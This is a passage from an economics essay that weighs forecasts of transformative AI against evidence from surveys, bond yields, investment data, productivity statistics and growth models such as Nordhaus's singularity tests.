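Months of argument and the prospect of prizes barely narrowed the gap. People who specialise in AI risk have usually chosen the field because they were already worried, so their higher numbers need some discounting. But the superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about elections and wars a few months ahead, and they have since done badly on AI. In 2022 they gave AI about a 2% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave it about 9%, and it happened in July 2025. That is a good reason to trust the superforecasters'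 timelines less, but only a weak reason to doubt their extinction forecasts, because a person can underestimate how fast AI improves and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the round conducted in April and May. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. To avoid endless argument about whether such a system exists, it asked when most of the panel would agree that it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' corresponding date was 2047. Because the experts' 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, the chance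 they imply for AGI by 2050 is only about 40% (half of 80%), and their unconditional median is probably in the late 2050s.

The same survey suggests that these dates are too late. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The experts did not expect AI to reach eight hours until 2030. By late 2026, leading models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though not always with 80% reliability.

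### What economists expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities also surveyed 69 leading economists. The institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports the results, which are the best evidence so far of what the profession thinks. The economists expected AI to improve a great deal by 2030 but the economy to change very little. Their median forecast for American growth was 2.5% a year, slightly above the figure of about 2% in most official projections.

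In the fastest of the survey's three possible paths for AI, AI by 2030 runs companies as well as a very competent chief executive, outperforms every software engineer and controls robots that do nearly all industrial work faster than people. Economists gave a 14% chance that this path would fit 2030 best of the three. They could not answer "none of these", so 14% is not quite their probability that it will come true. Even in that world, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year, with an 80% range of 1% to 7% for 2050, far below Davidson's 30% threshold for explosive growth.

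Many economists explained this by pointing to earlier technologies, such as electricity, that took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and tasks that still need people. In the working paper on the survey, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive. This suggests that better AI may not settle the argument, and that the economists' views probably aren't due simply to a failure to notice AI progress.

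Still, 3.5% growth seems low for a world in which machines can do almost all work. Essential tasks that still need people could hold growth back, but the survey's fastest scenario leaves few such tasks. Lags can explain modest growth in 2030 more easily than in 2050.

### Why a boom and an apocalypse would both raise interest rates

Surveys cost the respondents nothing, whereas investors in government bonds have trillions of dollars at stake. In 2023 three young economists at Stanford, MIT and Oxford proposed to use those bonds as a forecast of AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from a textbook formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

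r = ρ + θ × g

Here g is expected growth in consumption, θ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time, and ρ measures how heavily they discount the future, including because they might not live to see it.

Someone who expects to be far richer next year has little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer a high interest rate to persuade them to lend. If θ is 1 and ρ is 1%, then growth of 2% implies a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. The risk of extinction also raises interest rates, because it raises ρ. If there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead in a year, someone who borrows $10 at zero interest will repay only $5 on average, so borrowing is attractive until the rate reaches 100%. Investors who expect a takeoff should therefore push up long-term interest rates whether they expect it to end well or badly.

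Chow and colleagues then worked out how much rates should rise. They assumed that transformative AI would lead to extinction with a probability of 15% and otherwise to growth of 30% a year. These are the model's results for the 30-year rate:

| Probability of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
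| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that markets put a very low probability on a takeoff within ten years and a low one on a takeoff within 30 to 50. If the markets were wrong, investors could make large profits by betting on higher rates. A rise of three points would cut the value of $17 trillion of Treasury bonds by about 12%, or roughly $2 trillion.

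The conclusion is strong for very short timelines but weak for moderate ones. Without AI, the model predicts a rate of 2.8%, 1.2 points higher than the actual rate. An effect of 0.5 or 1.1 points is smaller than that error, so investors could have believed in a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 without it being detectable in interest rates. Expected growth is also only one of many influences on interest rates, though Chow and colleagues found that countries with higher expected growth tend to have higher real rates, using inflation-linked bonds and forecasts from 89 countries. Earlier studies, using other measures, had found a modest or even negative relationship.

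The extinction half of the argument has the same problem as the extinction contract. A trader who bets on rising rates profits only if other investors notice the danger before it kills them. Chow and colleagues accept this, but they reply that the problem arises only in a sudden takeoff of the kind Yudkowsky described, and that borrowing to spend now benefits the borrower even if the market never corrects itself. That is true for the individual, but such borrowing may not move the market, because lenders want collateral and a few worried people can borrow only so much. People who expect extinction also might not spend much more. Many might prefer to plan for the future in which they survive, since it is the only one where their savings matter.

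There is some evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner. In Malawi, families saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Nobody has comparable evidence about a danger that threatens everyone at once.

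Growth need not raise interest rates either. A fuller version of the formula subtracts a term for uncertainty:

r = ρ + θ × g − ½ × θ² × variance of growth

With θ at 2, four extra points of expected growth raise the rate by eight points. If investors also become so unsure about growth that its standard deviation is 20 percentage points, the last term lowers the rate by eight points, because people save more when the future might be either wonderful or terrible. The two effects then cancel. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises another objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues acknowledge a related exception. If AI creates desirable new goods, people may value extra money in the future as much as they do today, and so have no reason to save less.

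The effect on interest rates also depends on how the gains from AI are distributed. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has published models that predict opposite effects. In Maresca (2025), *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, households receive AI's future income in proportion to their wealth when AI arrives, and competition for that wealth pushes one-year rates to between 10% and 16%. In a later model, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. So economists who accept the same premise about AI disagree even on whether it would raise or lower rates.

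### Bond yields when a new model comes out

A more direct test is to see how bonds react to news about AI. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi first tried this in 2025. In a July 2026 revision of their paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, they examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, long-term American bond yields fell around these releases, whereas the simplest version of Chow's theory predicts a rise. The average fall was more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and yields were still lower six weeks later.

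Other events also move bond yields, and 30 dates is a small sample, so Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates and checked how often these produced equally large movements. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, the result was significant over a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release (p = 0.039) but not over 30 days (p = 0.13). They also used Metaculus forecasts to classify the releases. The forecast date of general AI moved closer after 17 releases and further away after 13, and yields fell mainly around the 17.

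The first version of the paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), concluded that new AI models led investors to expect less growth, to worry less about extinction, or both. In the 2026 version's simple model, the average release either lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by 0.098 points. It would be odd for faster AI progress to have either effect. The revised paper adds other explanations, for example that AI may enrich people who save a lot and want safe assets, or that it may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.

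The size of the effect is also suspicious. A fall of a tenth of a point, repeated 30 times, would add up to three points, but ten-year yields were higher at the end of 2025 than in November 2022. Either something else pushed yields up on other days, or the measured effect is too large. A follow-up by Dan Björkegren, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around the release of closed models and rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download. Investors do seem to react to AI news even in the bond market, which has no direct connection with AI. But we can't tell from these studies whether investors expect a takeoff, and the direction of the reaction doesn't support the idea that they expect a fast one.

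### A trillion dollars of data centres

Stock prices are harder to interpret than bond prices, because a high share price can reflect either optimism or fear. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board paper written mostly by AI agents, models investors who buy AI shares as insurance, since the shares would be worth a lot if a singularity took away their livelihood. High prices would then partly reflect fear of that outcome.

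*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) looks instead at what companies spend. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. The companies' forecasts for 2026 total about $755 billion, or 2.4% of American GDP, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1.09 trillion for 2027. Companies spending at this level could go bankrupt unless their profits grow to match.

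The model turns that spending into a growth forecast. In it, the amount of capital worth owning is proportional to productivity, so a company that expects its machines to become twice as productive should eventually own twice as many. Wachter and Wachter assume that the last dollar of investment just breaks even. The planned spending then makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector rises to about 2.7 times its earlier level, which would add 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030 in total. They next allow a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. If both happen, the extra growth by 2030 is 58 points, or roughly 12% a year. (The paper's introduction puts the figure at about 40 points.)

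In the model, expected long-run growth is about 7% a year, yet the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point because the future is so uncertain. If that is right, low interest rates are compatible with much more optimism than Chow and colleagues first inferred. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

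The method's main weakness is that it assumes companies can predict the returns on their investments. Telecommunications firms invested about 1.5% of GDP at the peak of the late-1990s boom. The same method would have forecast enormous profits from that spending, but many of the firms went bankrupt. Companies may also overspend because each fears being left behind, even if they would all be better off spending less. And although Wachter and Wachter work at an East Coast university and a hedge fund, their main evidence is the behaviour of a few large technology companies, most of them on the West Coast. The spending shows that these companies mean what they say about AI, but only the willingness of ordinary lenders and shareholders to fund it suggests that people outside their culture would have reached the same view.

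## The economics of stagnation in the 2010s

A few economists in the 2010s asked whether growth might explode, but many more tried to explain why it had slowed. ITIF's *No More Growth* (2012), a commentary from a Washington think tank, described a vigorous debate in which Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT expected robust productivity growth and Tyler Cowen of George Mason University expected stagnation. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University had just joined Cowen's side. A year later, Lawrence Summers of Harvard argued that weak spending was to blame. People often group Gordon, Cowen and Summers as stagnationists, but the three gave different explanations for the slowdown, and AI affects their arguments differently.

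### Gordon on inventions that can happen only once

Since the 1950s economists had mostly treated growth as a process that goes on forever. Gordon (2012), in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, pointed out that there was hardly any before 1750, and suggested that the 250 years since then might be a unique episode. He tracked American progress by output per hour of work, or labour productivity:

| Period | Annual growth in output per hour | Gordon's explanation |
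|---|---|---|
| 1891–1972 | 2.3% | Electricity, engines, plumbing and their spin-offs |
| 1972–1996 | 1.4% | Most of those gains had already happened |
| 1996–2004 | 2.5% | The web and e-commerce |
| 2004–2012 | 1.3% | The benefits of computers had faded |

In Gordon's view, many of the great improvements could happen only once. Travel went from the speed of a horse to that of a Boeing 707 by 1958 and has not become faster since. In 1885 the average housewife in North Carolina walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water, and running water ended that work for good. Gordon liked to ask audiences whether they would rather give up everything invented since 2002 or give up running water and indoor toilets, and they usually laughed because the answer was obvious.

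Computers raised productivity growth, but only briefly. If productivity had kept growing at its 1948–72 pace, an hour's work would have produced $83.20 of output in 2012. At the slower 1972–96 pace, it would have produced $49.60. The actual figure was $53.90, so the internet boom had closed only about 13% of the gap between the two projections.

Much of Gordon's pessimism comes from six "headwinds" unrelated to invention: an ageing population, stalled education, inequality, globalisation, environmental costs and debt. Even if innovation continued as it had in the two decades before 2007, he expected these to cut growth in income per person to half or less of its historical 1.9% a year. In *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*, Gordon (2018) found that slower productivity growth explained only half of the fall in GDP growth, from 3.2% a year in 1970–2006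 to 1.4% in 2006–16. AI could weaken some headwinds, since an ageing workforce matters less if machines can do the work, but it could easily make inequality worse.

Gordon's account of the past is persuasive, but it is weak evidence about the future. The fact that indoor plumbing could be invented only once tells us little about what else there is to invent. Gordon warned against predicting the end of innovation, and recalled an 1876 Western Union memo that dismissed the telephone. His 2016 book, *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, treated AI and robots as part of a gradual process and forecast productivity growth of 1.2% a year until 2040. A takeoff could be enormous even though it would also be a one-off event in Gordon's sense, since machines can replace human labour only once.

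### Cowen on low-hanging fruit and Summers on demand

Cowen's short book *The Great Stagnation* (2011) argued that America had grown rich on "low-hanging fruit", such as free land, powerful technologies that were easy to apply, and bright children with little schooling, and that most of it was gone by the 1970s. The investor Peter Thiel shared this diagnosis. For evidence, Cowen relied more on family incomes than on productivity. The median family income roughly doubled between 1947 and 1973, then rose by only 22% over the next 31 years. He also suspected that official figures overstated recent growth, because they count much spending on government, health and education at cost, whether or not it achieves anything.

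Unlike Gordon, Cowen expected the stagnation to end. He wrote in his subtitle that America would "(eventually) feel better", and he saw the internet as a major invention that had so far produced more enjoyment than income. His argument is therefore compatible with a later boom, and AI could be the next source of easy growth.

Summers thought the problem was too little spending. At the International Monetary Fund in November 2013 he revived the term "secular stagnation", which the economist Alvin Hansen had used in 1938. Interest rates balance the amount people want to save against the amount firms want to invest. Summers suggested that the real (inflation-adjusted) rate needed for full employment might have fallen to minus 2% or minus 3%, partly because the rich were saving more and new technology companies needed little capital. Central banks cannot cut rates far below zero, so when inflation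 is low they may be unable to get real rates down that far. Spending then stays too low for full employment. In early 2014 American output was about 10% below what forecasters in 2007 had thought the economy could produce by then.

Weak demand can also slow productivity, because firms with weak sales buy less new equipment. But Summers's theory puts no limit on how good technology can become, so it is a weaker argument against a takeoff than Gordon's. Spending on data centres provides some of the investment that Summers thought was missing.

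### How to measure whether ideas are getting harder to find

The most careful evidence that innovation is getting harder came largely from Stanford, where three of its four authors worked. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, defined

research productivity = growth rate of productivity / effective number of researchers

If 100 researchers used to raise productivity by 2% a year, and it now takes 200 to do the same, research productivity has halved. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) counts effective researchers by dividing research spending by the average earnings of college-educated men, so a less talented researcher on a lower salary counts for less.

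Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, which is growth of 35% a year. They added up research spending at 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers and found that research effort had risen 18-fold by 2014. Since 18 times as many researchers were producing the same percentage growth, each was one eighteenth as productive, a fall of 6.8% a year. Other ways of counting the industry's research give productivity declines of 8-fold to 26-fold.

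| Case | Annual change in research productivity | Years to halve | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 (two measures) | −6.2% and −9.9% | 11 and 7 | 4.5 and 7.2 |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 | 3.4 |

The last column gives β, the percentage by which research productivity falls for each 1% of progress. (In the idea production function, β is 1 − φ.) Chips have a low β, even though research productivity in chips fell steeply, because chips improved enormously over the same period.

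In the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Research productivity did rise slightly on one measure for cotton yields, and it rose at about a fifth of the companies that Bloom and colleagues could follow for two decades. But the general decline is clear, and they kept the same conclusion in the version of their paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2020.

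The definition makes the decline sound worse than it is. It counts equal percentage improvements as equal numbers of ideas, although a 1% increase in the transistors on a modern chip adds far more transistors than an entire chip had in 1971. Bloom and colleagues admit that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

Their result also doesn't explain the slowdown that worried Gordon. By their figures, research productivity fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s, which implies a fall of about fivefold between the 1930s and the 1960s, when the economy was growing quickly. *Ideas getting harder to find*, a draft essay on the Progress Forum, points out that stagnation doesn't follow just because ideas are harder to find, since research effort can grow to compensate.

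### The burden of knowledge

One reason for the decline may be that researchers have more to learn. Benjamin Jones (2008) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the “Death of the Renaissance Man”* that people cannot inherit an education the way they can inherit a factory, so as knowledge accumulates, each new generation has to study for longer or specialise more narrowly. Longer study leaves fewer years for inventing, and specialists need colleagues to complete projects.

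Jones, also at Northwestern, tested this on American patents. He found birth dates for about 56,000 inventors on a public website and calculated that inventors' age at their first patent was rising by 0.66 years per decade. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 by the end of the 1990s, and inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch fields. The inventors whose birth dates he found were not a random sample, but the trend towards larger teams appears in all 36 technological categories of the full data.

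AI's effect on research depends heavily on whether this burden of knowledge or a shortage of easy discoveries explains the fall in research productivity. Training a capable model is expensive, but every copy starts with everything the original learned, and one model can cover many specialities. AI systems doing research would therefore largely escape the burden, but a real shortage of discoveries would still slow them because difficult experiments would be difficult for them too. Jones treats the burden as either a cause of the apparent shortage or an additional problem, and the patent data cannot show how much each contributes.

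### What harder ideas imply for a takeoff

A one-off increase in research illustrates the case against a takeoff. If AI suddenly multiplied research effort by ten, and effort then grew at its old rate, productivity growth would also jump tenfold at first. But each advance makes the next one harder, so growth would gradually return to its old rate. In the long run, productivity would be higher than it would otherwise have been by a factor of 10^(1/β), which is about two when β is 3.4. That would be a large gain, but it would not be the explosive growth that a takeoff implies.

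This is the best economic reason to doubt Yudkowsky's picture of an AI that rapidly improves everything around it. It is a weaker reason to doubt rapid progress in a single technology. With β at 0.2, as for chips, the same tenfold increase would eventually make the technology 100,000 times better than it would otherwise have been, if physical limits allowed it. Nobody knows whether β for AI software is closer to that of chips or corn.

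The argument changes if research effort keeps growing quickly. With β at 3.4, steady productivity growth of 10% a year requires research effort to grow 3.4 times as fast, or 34% a year, doubling about every two years. The number of human researchers could never grow that fast, and American research effort has grown by only 4.3% a year since the 1930s. But if machines do the research and computer prices halve every two years, as Hanson assumed in 1998, a constant budget would pay for this growth. The economy could sustain it by reinvesting its own output only if a further condition holds, which later growth models specify.

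The findings of Bloom and colleagues rule out a takeoff that relies on a fixed number of brilliant machines, but not one in which the number of machines keeps growing. They are also very weak evidence about how well machines can do research, because nearly all the researchers in the data were human.

### Taller ladders and the J-curve

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern who shared the Nobel prize in 2025, disagreed with Gordon for years. He argued that science and technology advance each other. Telescopes and microscopes made new science possible in the seventeenth century, and computers and gene sequencing do so now. Even if researchers have already made the easy discoveries, he argued, better instruments let them make harder ones.

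Mokyr's argument has historical support, but Bloom's data show research productivity falling over decades in which researchers' tools improved enormously. Better tools have therefore at most slowed the decline. Mokyr's optimism is justified only if a new tool differs from earlier ones, as an AI that does the research itself might.

Mokyr also thought that official statistics miss much of the value of new products, many of which are free. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) mostly rejected this explanation, because several studies found that the missing output was too small to account for the slowdown. American productivity growth fell from 2.8% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3% in 2005–16, and productivity growth also slowed in 28 of 29 other rich countries. Yet AI was improving rapidly. Robert Solow had noticed a similar puzzle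 in 1987, when computers were widespread but their effect did not show up in the productivity statistics.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues preferred to explain slow productivity growth as a delay in the gains from AI. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and firms have to reorganise before they gain much from it. National accounts usually treat the time spent reorganising as a cost, although it creates a lasting asset.

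For example, suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. It moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI, so output drops to 90 units and measured productivity falls by 10%. When the ten return, the improved methods let all 100 workers make 120 units. Measured productivity then rises by a third, though the true improvement since the start is 20%. On a graph, the dip and recovery look like a letter J, a comparison Summers suggested to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who warned that some official figures could even have the wrong sign.

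The J-curve is plausible but convenient for optimists, because a disappointing decade looks the same whether firms are preparing for a boom or the technology is useless. We could distinguish the two only by a later rise in productivity. Even if the J-curve is entirely correct, it does not imply a takeoff, since growth might only return to the 2.8% of the internet boom.

### Productivity in 2025 and 2026

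In February 2026 Brynjolfsson, by then at Stanford, said that the rise in productivity had begun. The government had just cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 while output kept growing, so each worker must have produced more. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the past decade (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He called this a "harvest phase", but cautioned that it would take several more periods of growth to confirm a trend.

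The first official figures for productivity growth were 2.2% from the 2024 average to the 2025 average, and 2.8% from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*. So Brynjolfsson's estimate was reasonable, though it was close to the higher figure.

The economist Philip Luck doubts that AI had much to do with the recent rise in American productivity growth. In CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, he notes that productivity growth rose from 1.3% a year in 2013–19 to 2.4% since 2022, but output grew no faster than before because firms added fewer hours of work. In the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose to about 5% a year. Luck thinks firms kept too many workers during the pandemic and then let the number shrink. The industries that had held on to the most workers later cut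 back the most, while none of six measures of exposure to AI predicted which industries became more productive.

Luck's evidence is strong for the period it covers, but his industry data end in 2024, before companies used AI agents on a large scale. In more recent data, total factor productivity, adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment, grew by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026. Single-year estimates are noisy, but a large AI boom should have produced faster growth.

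The latest figures partly support both sides. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released in December, put productivity growth at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. Hours did not change, so this time the gain came entirely from higher output. But a single quarter is a poor guide, and over the whole year productivity rose by 2.4% and output by 2.6%. Since the end of 2019 productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% in 2007–19 and 2.2% since 1947. Workers' share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Machines replacing labour would be expected to cause such a fall, but other causes could too.

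Gordon's low-growth era therefore seems to have paused. But at 2.4% growth a year, output per hour takes 29 years to double, so these figures do not resemble a takeoff.

### Who changed their minds

Cowen has changed his mind about technology much more than about growth. By the end of 2020, he thought the great stagnation might be ending, after Covid vaccines were developed so quickly. In April 2025 he wrote that OpenAI's o3 model was already AGI. Yet earlier that year he had estimated that AI would add only about half a percentage point to annual growth, because slow institutions and other human bottlenecks would hold it back. That would have a large effect over several decades, but it is far from explosive growth. His estimate is still more optimistic than Daron Acemoglu's, which would leave Gordon's forecast almost unchanged.

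Summers had moved away from the secular stagnation hypothesis by early 2023, when he argued that interest rates would probably not return to their old lows. He has said that AI might be the most important general-purpose technology since the wheel or fire. In 2024, while on OpenAI's board, he said it could eventually replace almost all forms of human labour, but warned against expecting a productivity miracle within three to five years.

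Gordon seems to have moved least. He bet against Brynjolfsson's prediction that American productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Brynjolfsson is well ahead. On current figures, Gordon can win only if growth averages less than about 0.8% a year for the rest of the decade.

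## Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Productivity growth of 2% or 3% a year could reflect a short boom, a return to the twentieth-century average, or the first years of a takeoff. Nordhaus looked for tests to distinguish between these. He was best known for his work on the economics of climate change, for which he shared a Nobel prize in 2018. He defined the "singularity" as the point at which economic growth passes 20% a year. He circulated the first draft of his paper on the singularity in September 2015, revised it in January 2017 and published it in 2021.

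Nordhaus estimated that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. That alone implies nothing about the growth of the whole economy, because people also want food and houses, and firms also need workers, energy and materials. His central claim is that better computers raise long-run growth only if information is a good substitute for these other things, meaning an elasticity of substitution above one. Substitution can happen on the demand side, in what people buy, or on the supply side, in how firms produce, but only supply-side substitution can make growth rise without limit.

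### What people buy when information gets cheap

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described a "cost disease" in which sectors with slow productivity growth become relatively expensive. If people keep buying nearly as much from them, those sectors take a growing share of spending and lower average growth. Nordhaus considered the reverse, where people shift their spending towards whatever is getting cheaper, and called it "growth euphoria".

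Suppose productivity grows by 10% a year in information and not at all in handicrafts. The ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts then changes at a rate of

(σ − 1) × 10% a year

With σ at 1.25, the ratio of information spending to other spending rises by 2.5% a year. That is close to the record for computers, whose share of American consumption rose from about 2.0% to 2.6% in the decade after 2000. At that pace, information would take more than 150 years to reach half of all spending. Growth would then be 5%. It could never exceed 10%, because an average cannot be higher than its largest component, so even this extremely optimistic case would not produce a singularity.

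Nordhaus used American data on 89 categories of consumption to test whether spending shifts toward or away from goods whose relative prices fall. For the 48 categories with figures for the whole period from 1929 to 2012, a 10% fall in relative price went with a fall of about 4.5% in the share of spending. That implies an elasticity of roughly 0.56, so spending shifted away from goods that became relatively cheaper, as in Baumol's disease. This lowered growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

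The result is statistically weak (p = 0.047), and in the most recent period, 1990–2013, the estimate had the opposite sign but was not significant. Results for information products were mixed. Spending on internet access rose sharply as its price fell, but video equipment lost share even though its relative price fell by 11% a year. People presumably bought internet access partly because it was new, not only because it was cheap, so its rise is weak evidence about substitution.

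### Machines that pay for better machines

The supply-side model has two inputs:

Y = F(A × K, L)

K is information capital, and L is labour, which here stands for every other input as well. A is the productivity of information capital, and it grows at a constant rate h. People save a fraction s of output and turn it into new capital. Leaving out depreciation, the growth of output is

growth of Y = α × (h + s × Y/K) + (1 − α) × n

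where n is the growth rate of labour and α is capital's share of income. The term in the first bracket is the growth of effective capital, which comes partly from better machines (h) and partly from more of them (s × Y/K).

Growth depends on how α changes as machines become abundant. If σ equals one, α stays constant and growth settles at n + α × h/(1 − α). With α at one third, h at 10% and a constant population, growth is 5% a year. If σ is below one, α falls towards zero and growth falls towards n, so income per person stops growing however fast computers improve.

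If σ is above one, α rises towards one. Output then becomes proportional to A × K, which means that output per unit of capital, Y/K, rises as fast as A does, and

growth of Y = h + s × Y/K, with Y/K growing at rate h

If nearly all income already goes to capital, the capital stock is worth two years of output, people save 20% of their income and h is 10%, then growth is 10% + 20% × 0.5, or 20% a year. Seven years later, each machine is twice as productive, so growth is 30%. Growth reaches 50% after 14 years and 90% after 21. The growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date, so this is a Type I explosion.

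Nordhaus found this so surprising that he ran a simulation to check that it was not a mistake and would not take thousands of years to happen. He held labour constant and set h to 10% and σ to 1.25, only slightly above one. Growth passed 20% a year when capital's share of income reached about 80%, and it exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Slower progress in machines greatly delays the explosion but does not prevent it, as long as effective capital keeps growing faster than labour.

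### Soaring wages, vanishing share

By year 80 of the simulation, wages are growing by 200% a year, even though almost all income goes to the owners of capital. This is possible because, in this kind of production function, wages grow 1/σ times as fast as output per worker, or four fifths as fast when σ is 1.25. If output per worker rises 32-fold, wages rise 16-fold and labour's share of income halves.

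In Hanson's 1998 model, wages collapse because machines are perfect substitutes for people. Nordhaus got the same outcome for unskilled workers by assuming that machines replace them perfectly but replace skilled workers imperfectly. Unskilled wages then fall along with computer prices, while skilled wages soar. His historical parallel is the "lightning calculator", a person who could add several columns of figures at once. Nineteenth-century employers paid well for this skill until mechanical calculators made it worthless. Conversely, if computers replaced doctors and professors but not the people who plug in the equipment, everyone would end up in unskilled work, and wages would be much more equal.

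Nordhaus called the end state the "euthanasia of the laboring classes", adapting a phrase that Keynes applied to people who live off their capital. He also wrote, in the 2017 version, that the return on capital and real interest rates would fall to zero. That does not follow from his equations, in which output per unit of capital rises for ever and nearly all output goes to the owners of capital.

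Nordhaus thought superintelligent machines could be dangerous. He expected military and commercial rivals to catch up with whoever built them first, because even closely guarded secrets spread, and he counted the machines themselves among the possible adversaries. He thought one unethical designer could be enough to start an arms race, and that at least one human occupation, protecting people from machines, would survive.

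### Six tests on American data

The supply-side model predicts that several things should be visible as a singularity approaches. These are the results in the 2017 version:

| Test | American data | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Is the elasticity between capital and labour above one? | Nordhaus's estimates run from 0.48 to 1.27 | Ambiguous |
| Is productivity growth rising? | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
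| Is capital's share of income rising? | Up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive, but about a century away |
| Is the capital-output ratio rising ever faster? | It fell by 0.2% a year in 2000–12 | Negative |
| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | Up from 4.6% in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012 | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Are statistics hiding fast productivity growth? | No general acceleration outside information technology | Negative |

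The elasticity matters most, and the evidence on it is the least conclusive. Earlier studies put it anywhere from 0.7 to about 1.25. For American business since 1948, Nordhaus got 1.08 if he assumed that technical progress favoured neither machines nor workers, and 0.66 if he allowed for a steady bias towards one of them. When capital's share rises, it is hard to know whether machines are replacing people easily or technology has improved machines more. *A production function with variable elasticity of substitution greater than one* (Chilarescu, 2021) cites a 2020 study that found a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the whole American economy. That range is below 1, which would imply stagnation rather than a singularity. Information equipment had a more promising elasticity of about 1.6 since 1929, but the figure for computers was only 0.6 after 2000.

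A low elasticity today may not rule out a singularity. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), capital and labour are complements at any given level of automation. But firms gather data as they produce, the data make machines better at more tasks, and machines gradually take over those tasks. Output can then become infinite in finite time, even if economists measure an elasticity below one along the way. Estimates from past data reflect how people and machines divided work at the time, and AI may change that division.

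Capital's share of income passes the test because it has risen, but the reasons for the rise are unclear. Some of it may come from housing or measurement problems. Nordhaus extended the trend since 2000 in a straight line and found that capital's share would reach 80%, the level at which growth took off in his simulation, in about 2100, give or take 20 years. Newer data hardly change this estimate. Labour's share of output is now 52.7%, which leaves 47.3% for everything else. If that remainder grows by 0.47 points a year, it will reach 80% in about 70 years.

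The rise in information capital is also less impressive when broken down by type. Information equipment fell from 4.5% of the capital stock in 1990 to 3.7% in 2012, and only intellectual property, such as software and research, kept growing. Nordhaus again used 80% as the threshold, which is questionable. All capital in his simulation is information capital, so the 80% there is capital's share of income, not information capital's share of the capital stock.

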